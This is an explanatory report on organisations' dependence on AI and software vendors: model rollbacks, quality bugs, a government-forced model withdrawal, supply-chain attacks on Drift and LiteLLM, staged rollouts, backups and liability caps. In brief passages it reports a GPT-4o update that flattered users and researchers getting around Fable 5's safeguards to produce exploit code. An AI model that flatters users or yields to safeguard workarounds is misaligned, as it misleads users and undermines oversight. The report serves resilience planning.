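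OpenAI watched users' feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, but it is unknown how many of them used the new version.

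Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, OpenAI's had nothing to repair. But OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already followed, and it acknowledged that many had begun asking ChatGPT about deeply personal matters. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance.

### Weeks of worse answers from Claude

Anthropic took much longer to correct a decline in Claude's answers later that year. Users began complaining in August 2025, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic eventually found three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, they sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too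 often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had countermeasures in place for all three bugs by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, more than a month after the decline began. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, so customers could have received worse answers from an unchanged version of Claude. InfoQ notes that developers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. Using several kinds of chips protects Anthropic if one supplier fails, but also creates more places for such bugs.

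Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two related products in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about their quality to three changes.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
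| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every step, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Coding performance fell by 3% on one test |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked, while the second was an ordinary programming mistake. The mistake got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, one by suppressing it in most internal sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

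Afterwards, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

In its account, Anthropic does not say how many users were affected. It credits users' reports with leading it to the faults, although it had been looking into complaints since early March. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says that users assumed the problem was their own. It also says that Anthropic degraded the product silently, which is not quite fair, since Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

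Companies that called the same models from their own software through Anthropic's API saw none of these faults. Two organisations that used Opus 4.6 in March could therefore have had quite different experiences of it.

### Why worse answers are harder to notice than a crash

A model that has become slightly worse still gives mostly good answers, so a decline can look like bad luck. Suppose a coding tool completes 90% of a company's tasks, and a change cuts this to 87%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that drop from bad luck by the usual statistical standard, the company would need results from about 1,800 tasks before the change and 1,800 after it. A team that gives the tool 20 tasks a day would need three months of records for each period, which is longer than any of the faults in Claude Code lasted.

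A provider handles far more tasks, but a fault may affect only some of them. If the same three-point drop occurs in one session in ten, the overall success rate falls by 0.3 points, and detecting it takes about 90 times as many tasks. Anthropic's deletion bug affected only sessions left idle for an hour. The first two changes also overlapped, and all three affected different groups of users on different dates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

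A software fault can raise customers' bills without making a model's answers wrong. LiteLLM is free software that passes an application's requests to models from many companies. Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper to process, but between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM interfered with it for people using Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. According to LiteLLM's incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026), the share of text that the cache could reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45% for the customers who complained, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers stayed correct, so the fault showed only in the cache statistics and the bill.

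### A model that disappeared after three days

Providers regularly retire older models, usually with notice, because every model they keep running occupies chips that a newer one could use. Retirement is more final for a remote model than for installed software. Maersk could keep running Windows 2000 after Microsoft stopped supporting it, though doing so was risky. Customers don't have even that option when a provider switches off a model that exists only on its own servers.

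A government can also force a withdrawal with no notice. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

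According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government had not published the order, and much of what outsiders know about it therefore comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

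The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the controls the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

The disruption was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies could have rebuilt their work around it. Anthropic's other models also kept running, so customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. An order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

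Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic added to satisfy the government. It blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, which makes the change easier to notice than the faults in Claude Code, but some users still complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

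### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over what Claude was allowed to do. Under a contract from July 2025, Claude became the first leading AI model approved for the government's classified networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused.

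On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told the Pentagon to bar its contractors, and the companies they work with, from doing business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). A contractor could therefore lose a tool because of a dispute between its customer and its supplier.

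The courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The California ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the department was going ahead with its move to other suppliers.

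Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. That fear was about future changes, but a vendor does have the power to change how its model behaves. NotPetya's victims suffered because an intruder took over their vendor's update channel, whereas the Pentagon was worried about the vendor itself, which would not need to break in.

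### What a customer has to redo

Replacing one model with another can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file, but making the replacement work properly takes longer. Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing the model, because each model behaves a little differently. The new model tended to write too much, so the company added the instruction to keep answers short. It tested the instruction for several weeks, but it still damaged coding quality in April. Anthropic made this mistake even though it had built both the model and the product. Its customers have less information and fewer testers, so they will probably make similar mistakes.

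A customer switching models has to rewrite its instructions to the model, test them on its own work and check that its other software can still read the answers. The new model may cost more or respond more slowly. A hospital or bank may also have to repeat its internal approvals.

The connections between tools and models can also fail. In February 2026, Claude Code began sending optional settings that Anthropic's own service accepted but the Claude services on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds rejected. LiteLLM, which relays requests to AI models, passed the settings on unchanged, and requests to those clouds failed for about three hours. Switching suppliers can therefore require changes even when the model stays the same.

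Unfinished work may be harder to move than new requests. OpenAI encrypts part of a model's reasoning and ties it to the customer account that created it. When LiteLLM sent the next step of a conversation to a different account, OpenAI's service could not decrypt the earlier reasoning and rejected the request. Tasks cannot always move even between two accounts at one provider, so customers will probably have to restart some tasks when they change providers.

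Federal agencies had six months for all of this, whereas Fable 5's customers had none.

### Stolen keys at Salesloft

Attackers have also broken into AI tools to reach the organisations that use them. Drift, Salesloft's AI agent, chats with potential customers on a business's website. It needs access to the business's other systems, such as its customer records in Salesforce. Businesses grant this access with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service into another without a password.

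Attackers were inside Salesloft's development platform at some point between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attack may have affected more than 700 organisations, a Google analyst told CyberScoop.

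Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen data for passwords and Amazon cloud access keys that businesses had left in their records. Drift's permissions limited what the attackers could reach directly. In Gmail, for example, they could open only the few accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. But a password found in the stolen data could let them into systems that Drift had no permission to enter.

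On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, which closed that route for every customer at once. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. This proved wrong, and by 28 August Google was advising customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

### LiteLLM, hijacked twice

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 was closer to the M.E.Doc case, because customers installed a malicious version of the software. It began with another product, the security scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM ran automatically while preparing its releases. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up one that attackers had compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), two LiteLLM executives, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scanner could read the passwords LiteLLM used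 to publish new versions. The attackers stole these passwords and, on 24 March, published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index where programmers download Python software.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the malware collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed it and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's executives say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. *Compromised LiteLLM Packages* reports that the security company CloudSEK identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations. A summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also gives a figure of 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI wrote that summary. Neither number shows how many organisations had data stolen.

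The stolen keys still worked after the download was blocked, so each customer had to replace its own. An FBI official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* expected further break-ins and extortion in the following weeks. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March and reached several other programming tools.

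| | M.E.Doc, 2017 | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access gained** | Could run any command on customers' computers | Could read data in the services customers had connected | Stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it |
| **Organisations** | More than 2,000 confirmed in Ukraine, plus others abroad | More than 700 potentially affected | More than 2,500 potentially affected |
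| **Spread** | NotPetya copied itself across networks | Attackers copied data from one customer after another with an automated tool | Attackers moved between software tools, partly with stolen keys |
| **What stopped it** | The attackers stopped sending NotPetya after 3 hours 20 minutes | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens | PyPI blocked the two versions |

LiteLLM then tightened its release process, but attackers got in again. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published a malicious version. A digital signature lets customers confirm that a file comes from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since. This file did come from LiteLLM's system, so its signature was genuine and checking it would not have exposed the attack. M.E.Doc's customers also received malicious software from their vendor's own system in 2017. LiteLLM withdrew the version that day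 and said that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

These attacks matter for any organisation that tries to avoid depending on one AI provider. LiteLLM is a convenient way to use several providers, but a company that uses it may store the keys to all of them in one program and so come to depend on a new single vendor.

Companies can avoid some of this risk by using less of a vendor's software. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a Python library from the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral's service without using that library.

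### Agents with permission to act

Drift's attackers used the tokens directly and did not need to trick or control its AI model. An ordinary program with the same permissions would have been just as useful to them. AI agents are at risk partly because they need so many of these permissions. An agent that does an employee's work may need access to a company's email, customer records and code, while a chatbot that only answers questions can work without them. Investigators cited by Infosecurity Magazine believe the group behind the LiteLLM attack chose tools because they run with high privileges and can reach passwords and keys, criteria that would also make agents attractive targets.

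A faulty update has already affected Claude Code, an agent that acts on customers' machines. The update deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, so it kept editing files and running commands without a record of why it had started. Users reported repetition and odd choices of tools, but Anthropic did not mention any serious damage in its account. The same bug could do much more damage in an agent that manages payments or servers, because some of those actions are hard to reverse.

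An attacker could also use an agent's update channel to send it harmful instructions, such as to copy keys or delete files. The two-sentence instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 reached users in a routine release. None of the attacks described here sent instructions to an agent this way, and the model might refuse them, whereas the M.E.Doc backdoor carried out its commands.

Agents could also leave less time to stop a hijacked package. If agents install software without waiting for a person, more organisations could be running a malicious version before the package index removes it.

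An AI counterpart of NotPetya would require attackers who had access and wanted to cause destruction. The attackers who hijacked Drift and LiteLLM wanted keys. Stolen keys are most useful while nobody knows they are missing, so the attackers had good reason not to break anything. But the malware in LiteLLM's October release also loaded tools for running commands remotely, much as the M.E.Doc backdoor did, and someone with that access could have wiped the machines.

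## Staged releases, narrower access and working backups

The two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes in March 2026. A company that waited a day before installing new software would have avoided both but received every genuine security fix a day late. Most defences against a vendor's faults have a similar drawback. Each also works against only some faults, so one that would have stopped CrowdStrike's file may do nothing against a hijacked update or a worse AI model.

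### Starting with 1% of machines

A staged rollout confines a fault to the first group if the fault appears before the release widens. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it crashed, and then stopped, only about 85,000 would have crashed. A small first group is less likely to reveal rare faults. A bug that crashes one machine in 100,000 would hit about 85 of the 8.5 million, but probably one or none of the first 85,000.

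Delaying an update also leaves machines exposed if the update blocks an attack already under way. Suppose a security company protects a million machines, and one in 10,000 of its updates crashes every machine that receives it. At CrowdStrike's rate of 10 to 12 updates a day, it would send out a bad update about every two and a half years. If every update goes to all the machines at once, an update crashes 100 machines on average. If it goes to 1% first, and to the rest two hours later only if those don't crash, the average falls to one.

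But for those two hours, 990,000 machines lack the new protection. If attackers can break into more than 50 machines per million an hour during the delay, the staged rollout does more harm than good, even if a break-in is no worse than a crash. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, the threshold drops to five per million an hour. Few updates protect against an attack that fast, so a staged rollout is a sensible default, perhaps with a quicker route for emergencies.

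The quicker route is risky too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare hurried to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It changed a setting across its whole network within seconds, and 28% of the applications behind that network stopped working for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The bot-detection file had caused its November outage less than three weeks earlier.

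### What CrowdStrike and Cloudflare changed

CrowdStrike now tries each new detection pattern on a small test group, then releases it to successively larger ones. It watches each group for crashes, false alarms and slow machines before moving to the next. Customers can choose where and when updates arrive. According to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*, they can also stay on a particular version of the content, and the sensor now switches to a safe mode when it detects that a computer keeps crashing.

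These changes would very probably have stopped the 2024 failure early, because the file crashed machines within minutes. Customer control is harder to use well, because delaying an update also delays its protection. A hospital could let its office laptops take new files immediately and make its servers wait a day, but the servers would lack the newest protection for that day. Microsoft has made part of the reform compulsory for its security partners, who must now release updates gradually and monitor them, as Microsoft's *Windows security* explains. A common rule also makes it harder for one vendor to skip the wait and advertise faster protection.

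Before its 2025 outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to customers on its free service, but it did not do this for configuration data. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up reported that by May 2026 the company had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps the previous one. If there is no previous file, the server lets visitors through with less protection.

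Cloudflare expects that the change behind the November outage would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Frequent updates are still possible because releases can overlap, and one Cloudflare system began more than 50 releases in a week. That system sends each change to free customers first and rolls it out more slowly to the most critical customers, so free customers bear more of the risk.

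Cloudflare also had to make sure its engineers could get in to make repairs, because its own security systems had locked staff out of the tools they needed during both outages. It built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026. These reforms also benefit AI users, since the November failure cut people off from ChatGPT and Claude.

### Faults that a test group does not reveal

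Faults in AI updates are harder to detect because a slightly worse answer is less obvious than a crash. If a provider handled a million tasks a day and sent 1% of them to a new version that succeeded three percentage points less often in one session in ten, it would need about eight days to distinguish the decline from chance. That assumes the provider is measuring the right thing. When OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group in 2025, the users liked it, so their approval did not reveal the problem.

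A hijacked update can pass every stage of a release if it causes no visible problems during the rollout. M.E.Doc's June 2017 update contained a backdoor that left the accounting program working normally for five days, so a test group would have had little to report. When the attackers sent out NotPetya, they controlled the vendor's update server and could have bypassed any stages the vendor had set.

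Customers might have benefited from delaying updates themselves. A company that installed each version of M.E.Doc a week late would not yet have had the June update on 27 June, and the earlier backdoored versions that ESET identified were more than five weeks old. But attackers who expect a week's delay can wait two weeks before using the backdoor. Delay protects against a hijacked update only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime, so customers who wait are partly relying on others to install it first.

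### Moving security software out of the kernel

A bad update that gets through can do less damage to a computer when the software it changes has fewer privileges. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the Windows kernel. Microsoft made the system generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

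Windows now detects certain events, such as a program starting or a file changing, and passes them to the security product. The product runs as an ordinary program and can have Windows block those events. If CrowdStrike's interpreter had worked this way in 2024, the bad file would probably have crashed one program and left the computer running, though with less protection.

The change has barely reached customers. Microsoft's *What's next* lists Sophos's product and Bitdefender's free antivirus for late 2026, CrowdStrike's Falcon for early 2027, and several others for the first half of that year. Microsoft's own Defender will only be in preview in early 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, described the system as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests CrowdStrike will keep its driver. A fault in that driver could still crash a machine. The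 announcement also covers only Windows 11, while many of the computers whose failure mattered most in 2024 were servers.

Moving security software out of the kernel would not have stopped NotPetya, which arrived through an accounting program, and it makes little difference for AI models that run on a provider's computers.

### Repairing machines from a distance

Microsoft has also automated some of the repairs that technicians had to make by hand in July 2024. When a Windows 11 computer repeatedly fails to start, a feature called quick machine recovery can load a small separate system, connect to the internet and search Windows Update for a fix. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts the computer. Windows Server 2025 gained the same feature with the October 2026 security update, according to Microsoft's *Configure quick machine recovery by using Group Policy*.

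Quick machine recovery may still not help businesses. Microsoft leaves it off on servers and company-managed PCs, so an administrator has to turn it on before anything goes wrong. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* adds that the feature works only over a wired connection or Wi-Fi with an ordinary shared password. Offices where employees sign in to the Wi-Fi with their own accounts would need cables. Someone must also have written a fix. That was easy for CrowdStrike's file because deleting it was enough.

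Technicians are getting more control over recovery. Microsoft's *Recovery Remote Management Overview*, updated in September 2026, describes how a company's management software can connect to a computer whose operating system will not start. In November, Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* announced a preview for servers, including those in distant data centres and branch offices.

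These tools can repair Windows, but they could not have decrypted the files of NotPetya's victims. Microsoft's *Windows Resiliency Initiative* also includes a feature that returns a PC to an earlier snapshot, but the PC stores that snapshot on its own drive, where malware like NotPetya could probably destroy it.

### Separating networks and limiting agents

Network separation would have been much more useful against NotPetya. This means dividing a company's network into zones and blocking any connection between them that its work does not require. The Odesa computer that ran M.E.Doc needed to reach the vendor and some accounting systems, but not a port terminal on another continent. If Maersk had divided its roughly 62,000 machines equally among 50 zones and the malware had stayed in one, the company would have lost about 1,240 of them.

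Separation fails if one administrator's login works in every zone, because malware can steal that login and use whatever connections the company still allows. A company therefore also needs to limit administrators' powers, which Adam Banks thought would have spared most of Maersk's machines. The main difficulty is finding out which connections the business needs, since blocking the wrong one can stop work. None of this would have helped with CrowdStrike's file, which each machine received directly from the vendor.

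AI agents need similar boundaries around what they can read and do. A company can give each agent its own key, limit the key to the records the agent needs and set it to expire. Narrow permissions like these limited what the Salesloft attackers could read directly.

The company also has to decide which actions an agent may take without approval. Ghanem suggests considering how serious the consequences are, whether they are reversible, how urgent the action is, how easy it is to check, and how exposed it is to attackers. An agent that answers customers' emails is very exposed, because anyone can write to it. It could safely look up an order, but a person should approve a change to a customer's bank details. An agent that disconnects an infected computer might reasonably act alone, since waiting is dangerous and staff can reconnect the machine later.

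Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the person sees the agent's conclusion first, because, as Ghanem points out, their judgement is then no longer independent of the model's. Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't stop it from giving wrong answers.

### Copies and procedures for working without the system

A power cut happened to save one copy of Maersk's directory by taking it offline. Staff can get the same protection deliberately. They might copy important data to a disk each night and then disconnect it, which would limit the loss to about a day's work. They would also need to keep older copies, because a copy of an accounting computer from 25 June 2017 would have contained the M.E.Doc backdoor, and restoring it could have let the attackers back in.

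The offline store should include whatever a recovery team needs before it can restore anything else, such as the directory, disk-encryption keys and staff telephone numbers. A trial restoration on spare machines is the best way to find out what is missing.

Customers of an AI provider cannot back up a model that runs only on the provider's servers, but they can keep copies of the instructions they give it, the tests they use to judge it and its past answers. With these they could set up a replacement much faster.

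Some work also has to continue while the system is down. Maersk's improvised bookings through WhatsApp kept some business going but scattered customers' information across systems the company did not control. After Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether employees had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo those changes. Companies could write a procedure in advance that sets out which work matters most, who may approve it and how staff should enter paper records into the system afterwards.

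### Switching to another model

Customers can guard against an outage by switching to a second AI provider, but both providers can be down at once, as happened in September 2026. In *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, Cornelißen (2026) sets three conditions for a working backup. It must run on different infrastructure, the customer must have tried it beforehand, and switching must not require changing the program's code. An administrator can change a provider's address in a settings file in minutes, but Cornelißen estimates that altering and re-releasing the software takes half a day, longer than the September outage lasted.

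The backup also has to perform well enough. Customers who bypassed Cloudflare during its outage often had slower sites. Hicks, in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, advises companies to understand such losses in advance and set clear criteria for switching. Some companies returned to Cloudflare soon after the repair, while others seem to have waited up to a day to be sure it was stable.

Spare capacity is the condition a single customer can do least about. Suppose three AI providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests, and each could handle a fifth more than it does now. If the largest fails and all its customers switch, the other two have room for only one in five of the displaced requests. Retries then add to the load, as they did on Cloudflare's control panel after its outage. A customer can reserve capacity with a second provider, but it then pays for capacity it rarely uses.

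A second hosted model is only one of the possible backups.

| Backup | Cost | Quality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider's model | Low while unused, unless the customer reserves capacity | Can be close to the main model's | May share suppliers with the first, or run out of capacity |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Hardware and upkeep, even while unused | Usually lower on difficult work | Can handle only as much work as the hardware allows |
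| Human staff | High for each task | Better at unusual cases, but slower | Too few people, and skills that fade |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which Cornelißen considers the most independent AI option. Cornelißen thinks a fairly modest one is enough for summaries, code completion and most everyday work, but the article gives no measurements to support this. Cornelißen also concedes that hosted models are stronger and cheaper to start with, and says that a three-hour outage does not justify rebuilding everything.

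Differences in quality can matter a lot on harder tasks. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, a company that fell back from the best model to an average one would have had about six times as many failures. That increase might be acceptable for drafts that somebody will read, but much less so for code that goes straight into use.

The cost of a backup per hour of outage depends on how often the company needs it. At the rate of Claude's outages between July and September 2026, a customer would lose about 77 hours of service a year. If a local system costs $20,000 a year and is used only as a backup, the company pays about $260 for each hour of outage it covers. If the system also handles simple work every day, the cost is easier to justify, and employees will notice if it stops working.

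Human staff do not depend on any AI provider, but a company that has replaced most of them cannot rehire them for an outage that lasts an afternoon. If a model answers 800 of a help desk's 1,000 daily questions and ten employees answer the other 200, those employees cannot answer all 1,000 when the model is unavailable. They can answer the urgent ones if they have the records they need and still know how to do the work.

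### Keeping a fixed version

Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, so a newer one does not replace it without warning. The customer can then test the new version on its own tasks and move a few users to it first. If a company's software was calling an older version, this would have protected the company from an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

A model's answers can get worse even if the model itself doesn't change. The three bugs that affected Claude in 2025 were in the systems that run the models, and the Claude Code faults of 2026 were in the software around them. A provider can also add a filter, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5. Providers eventually retire old versions, so a customer that has put off every upgrade may have to adjust to several changes at once.

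A company that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version as long as its computers can run it. Nobody can withdraw the file remotely, but the company gets no corrections unless it installs them. CrowdStrike's customers make the same trade-off when they stay on an older version of its detection content.

### Tracing one insurer's dependence

A hypothetical insurer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud to sort 2,000 claims a day and keeps one of OpenAI's models as a backup. Because the two models come from different companies, the insurer believes that one failure cannot stop both. To check, its staff follow one claim from the scanner to the final decision and write down what each step needs.

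| Layer | Main route | Backup route | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned claims | Amazon data centre in Virginia | The same | Yes |
| Program that sends requests and holds the keys | The same data centre | The same program | Yes |
| Model | Claude | OpenAI's model | No |
| Computers that run the model | Amazon's cloud | OpenAI's suppliers | Unknown |
| Instructions to the model | The insurer's claims rules | The same rules | Yes |
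| Training data | Largely public text | Largely public text | Probably in part |

As the first two rows show, if the data centre in Virginia fails, the insurer cannot send claims to OpenAI's model, even if the model is running normally. If the data centre is down 0.1% of the time, the insurer will lose almost nine hours a year, however reliable the two models are. A third model would not help, because its requests would go through the same program.

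The insurer puts a second copy of the program and the latest claims with a different cloud company. On a quiet Sunday, it tests the backup by blocking access to its systems in Virginia. The backup starts, but nobody can sign in because the login service also runs in Virginia. Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem in November 2025. The insurer adds an emergency login outside Virginia and repeats the test.

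The last two rows concern wrong answers instead of outages. Ghanem notes that choosing a different vendor does not remove overlaps in training data or in the tools and instructions around a model. For example, an error in the insurer's rules about flood damage would cause both models to give wrong answers. To measure how often both models are wrong on the same claim, staff test them on 500 old claims with known correct outcomes. Claude gets 40 wrong and OpenAI's model gets 50 wrong, including 25 claims that both get wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only about four claims.

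Given those results, the second model is a reasonable backup when the first is down but a poor check on the first model's decisions. To check those decisions, the insurer has employees decide a random sample of claims each week before they see either model's recommendation.

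## Liability, insurance and oversight of critical providers

How much a vendor spends on preventing failures depends partly on what a failure would cost it, and contracts usually keep that cost low. A typical business software contract excludes lost profits and caps the vendor's liability at roughly the fees the customer paid, often over one year. A customer that pays $1 million a year for a security product and loses $50 million in an outage may therefore recover $1 million at most.

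### How liability caps affect a vendor's care

CrowdStrike's lawyers said in August 2024 that the company's contract with Delta limited any damages to single-digit millions of dollars, compared with the $500 million that Delta says it lost. Suppose CrowdStrike owed at most $5 million to each of the 124 Fortune 500 companies that Parametrix counted as disrupted, or $620 million in total. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such a failure by one percentage point would save those customers an average of about $54 million a year, but would save CrowdStrike at most $6.2 million a year in damages. If damages were its only concern, CrowdStrike would not pay $20 million a year for the safeguard, even though its customers would gain far more.

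The risk of losing customers gives a vendor a reason to prevent failures beyond its capped liability. Without the caps, a vendor would have to charge much more or risk bankruptcy, which would leave its customers with little compensation and no working product. Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate of losses from the 2024 outage exceeds CrowdStrike's revenue in the previous financial year, which was about $3.1 billion.

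### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Delta sued CrowdStrike on 25 October 2024. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the airline alleged breach of contract, gross negligence and deceptive business practices, among other things. Delta estimated that its cancelled flights had affected about 1.3 million people. CrowdStrike filed its own suit in response.

The claim of gross negligence matters most because Georgia's courts generally do not let a contract protect a company from liability for it. Gross negligence in Georgia means failing to take even slight care, unlike ordinary negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. If Delta can prove gross negligence, the liability cap may not apply.

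On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court allowed most of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike to proceed. As KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports, she pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. She also cited the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

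Ellerbe also let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike installed the update "without its knowledge or consent". In 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the sensor but not new data files, so the dispute is partly about what Delta had agreed to. CrowdStrike says the subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*.

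At that stage a judge reads the complaint generously and asks only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not decide who was right. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes Ellerbe calling this standard "indulgent". The case then moved towards discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and a possible trial. No verdict or settlement seems to have been announced since. The US government closed its investigation of Delta's disruption in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

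A verdict awarding Delta more than the liability cap would give every vendor of automatic updates a strong reason to test each file on real machines. Other vendors would learn much less from a confidential settlement.

Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. The passengers also had no contract with CrowdStrike, so they were poorly placed to recover anything from it.

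### What AI providers promise

AI providers use similar caps. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limited each company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded lost profits. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, had a comparable limit. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

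The companies differed more in what they promised about outages. OpenAI offered 99.9% uptime to customers who reserved capacity. Anthropic described 99.5% uptime as a target for its priority service. Google gave credits against future bills when a covered service missed its uptime commitment.

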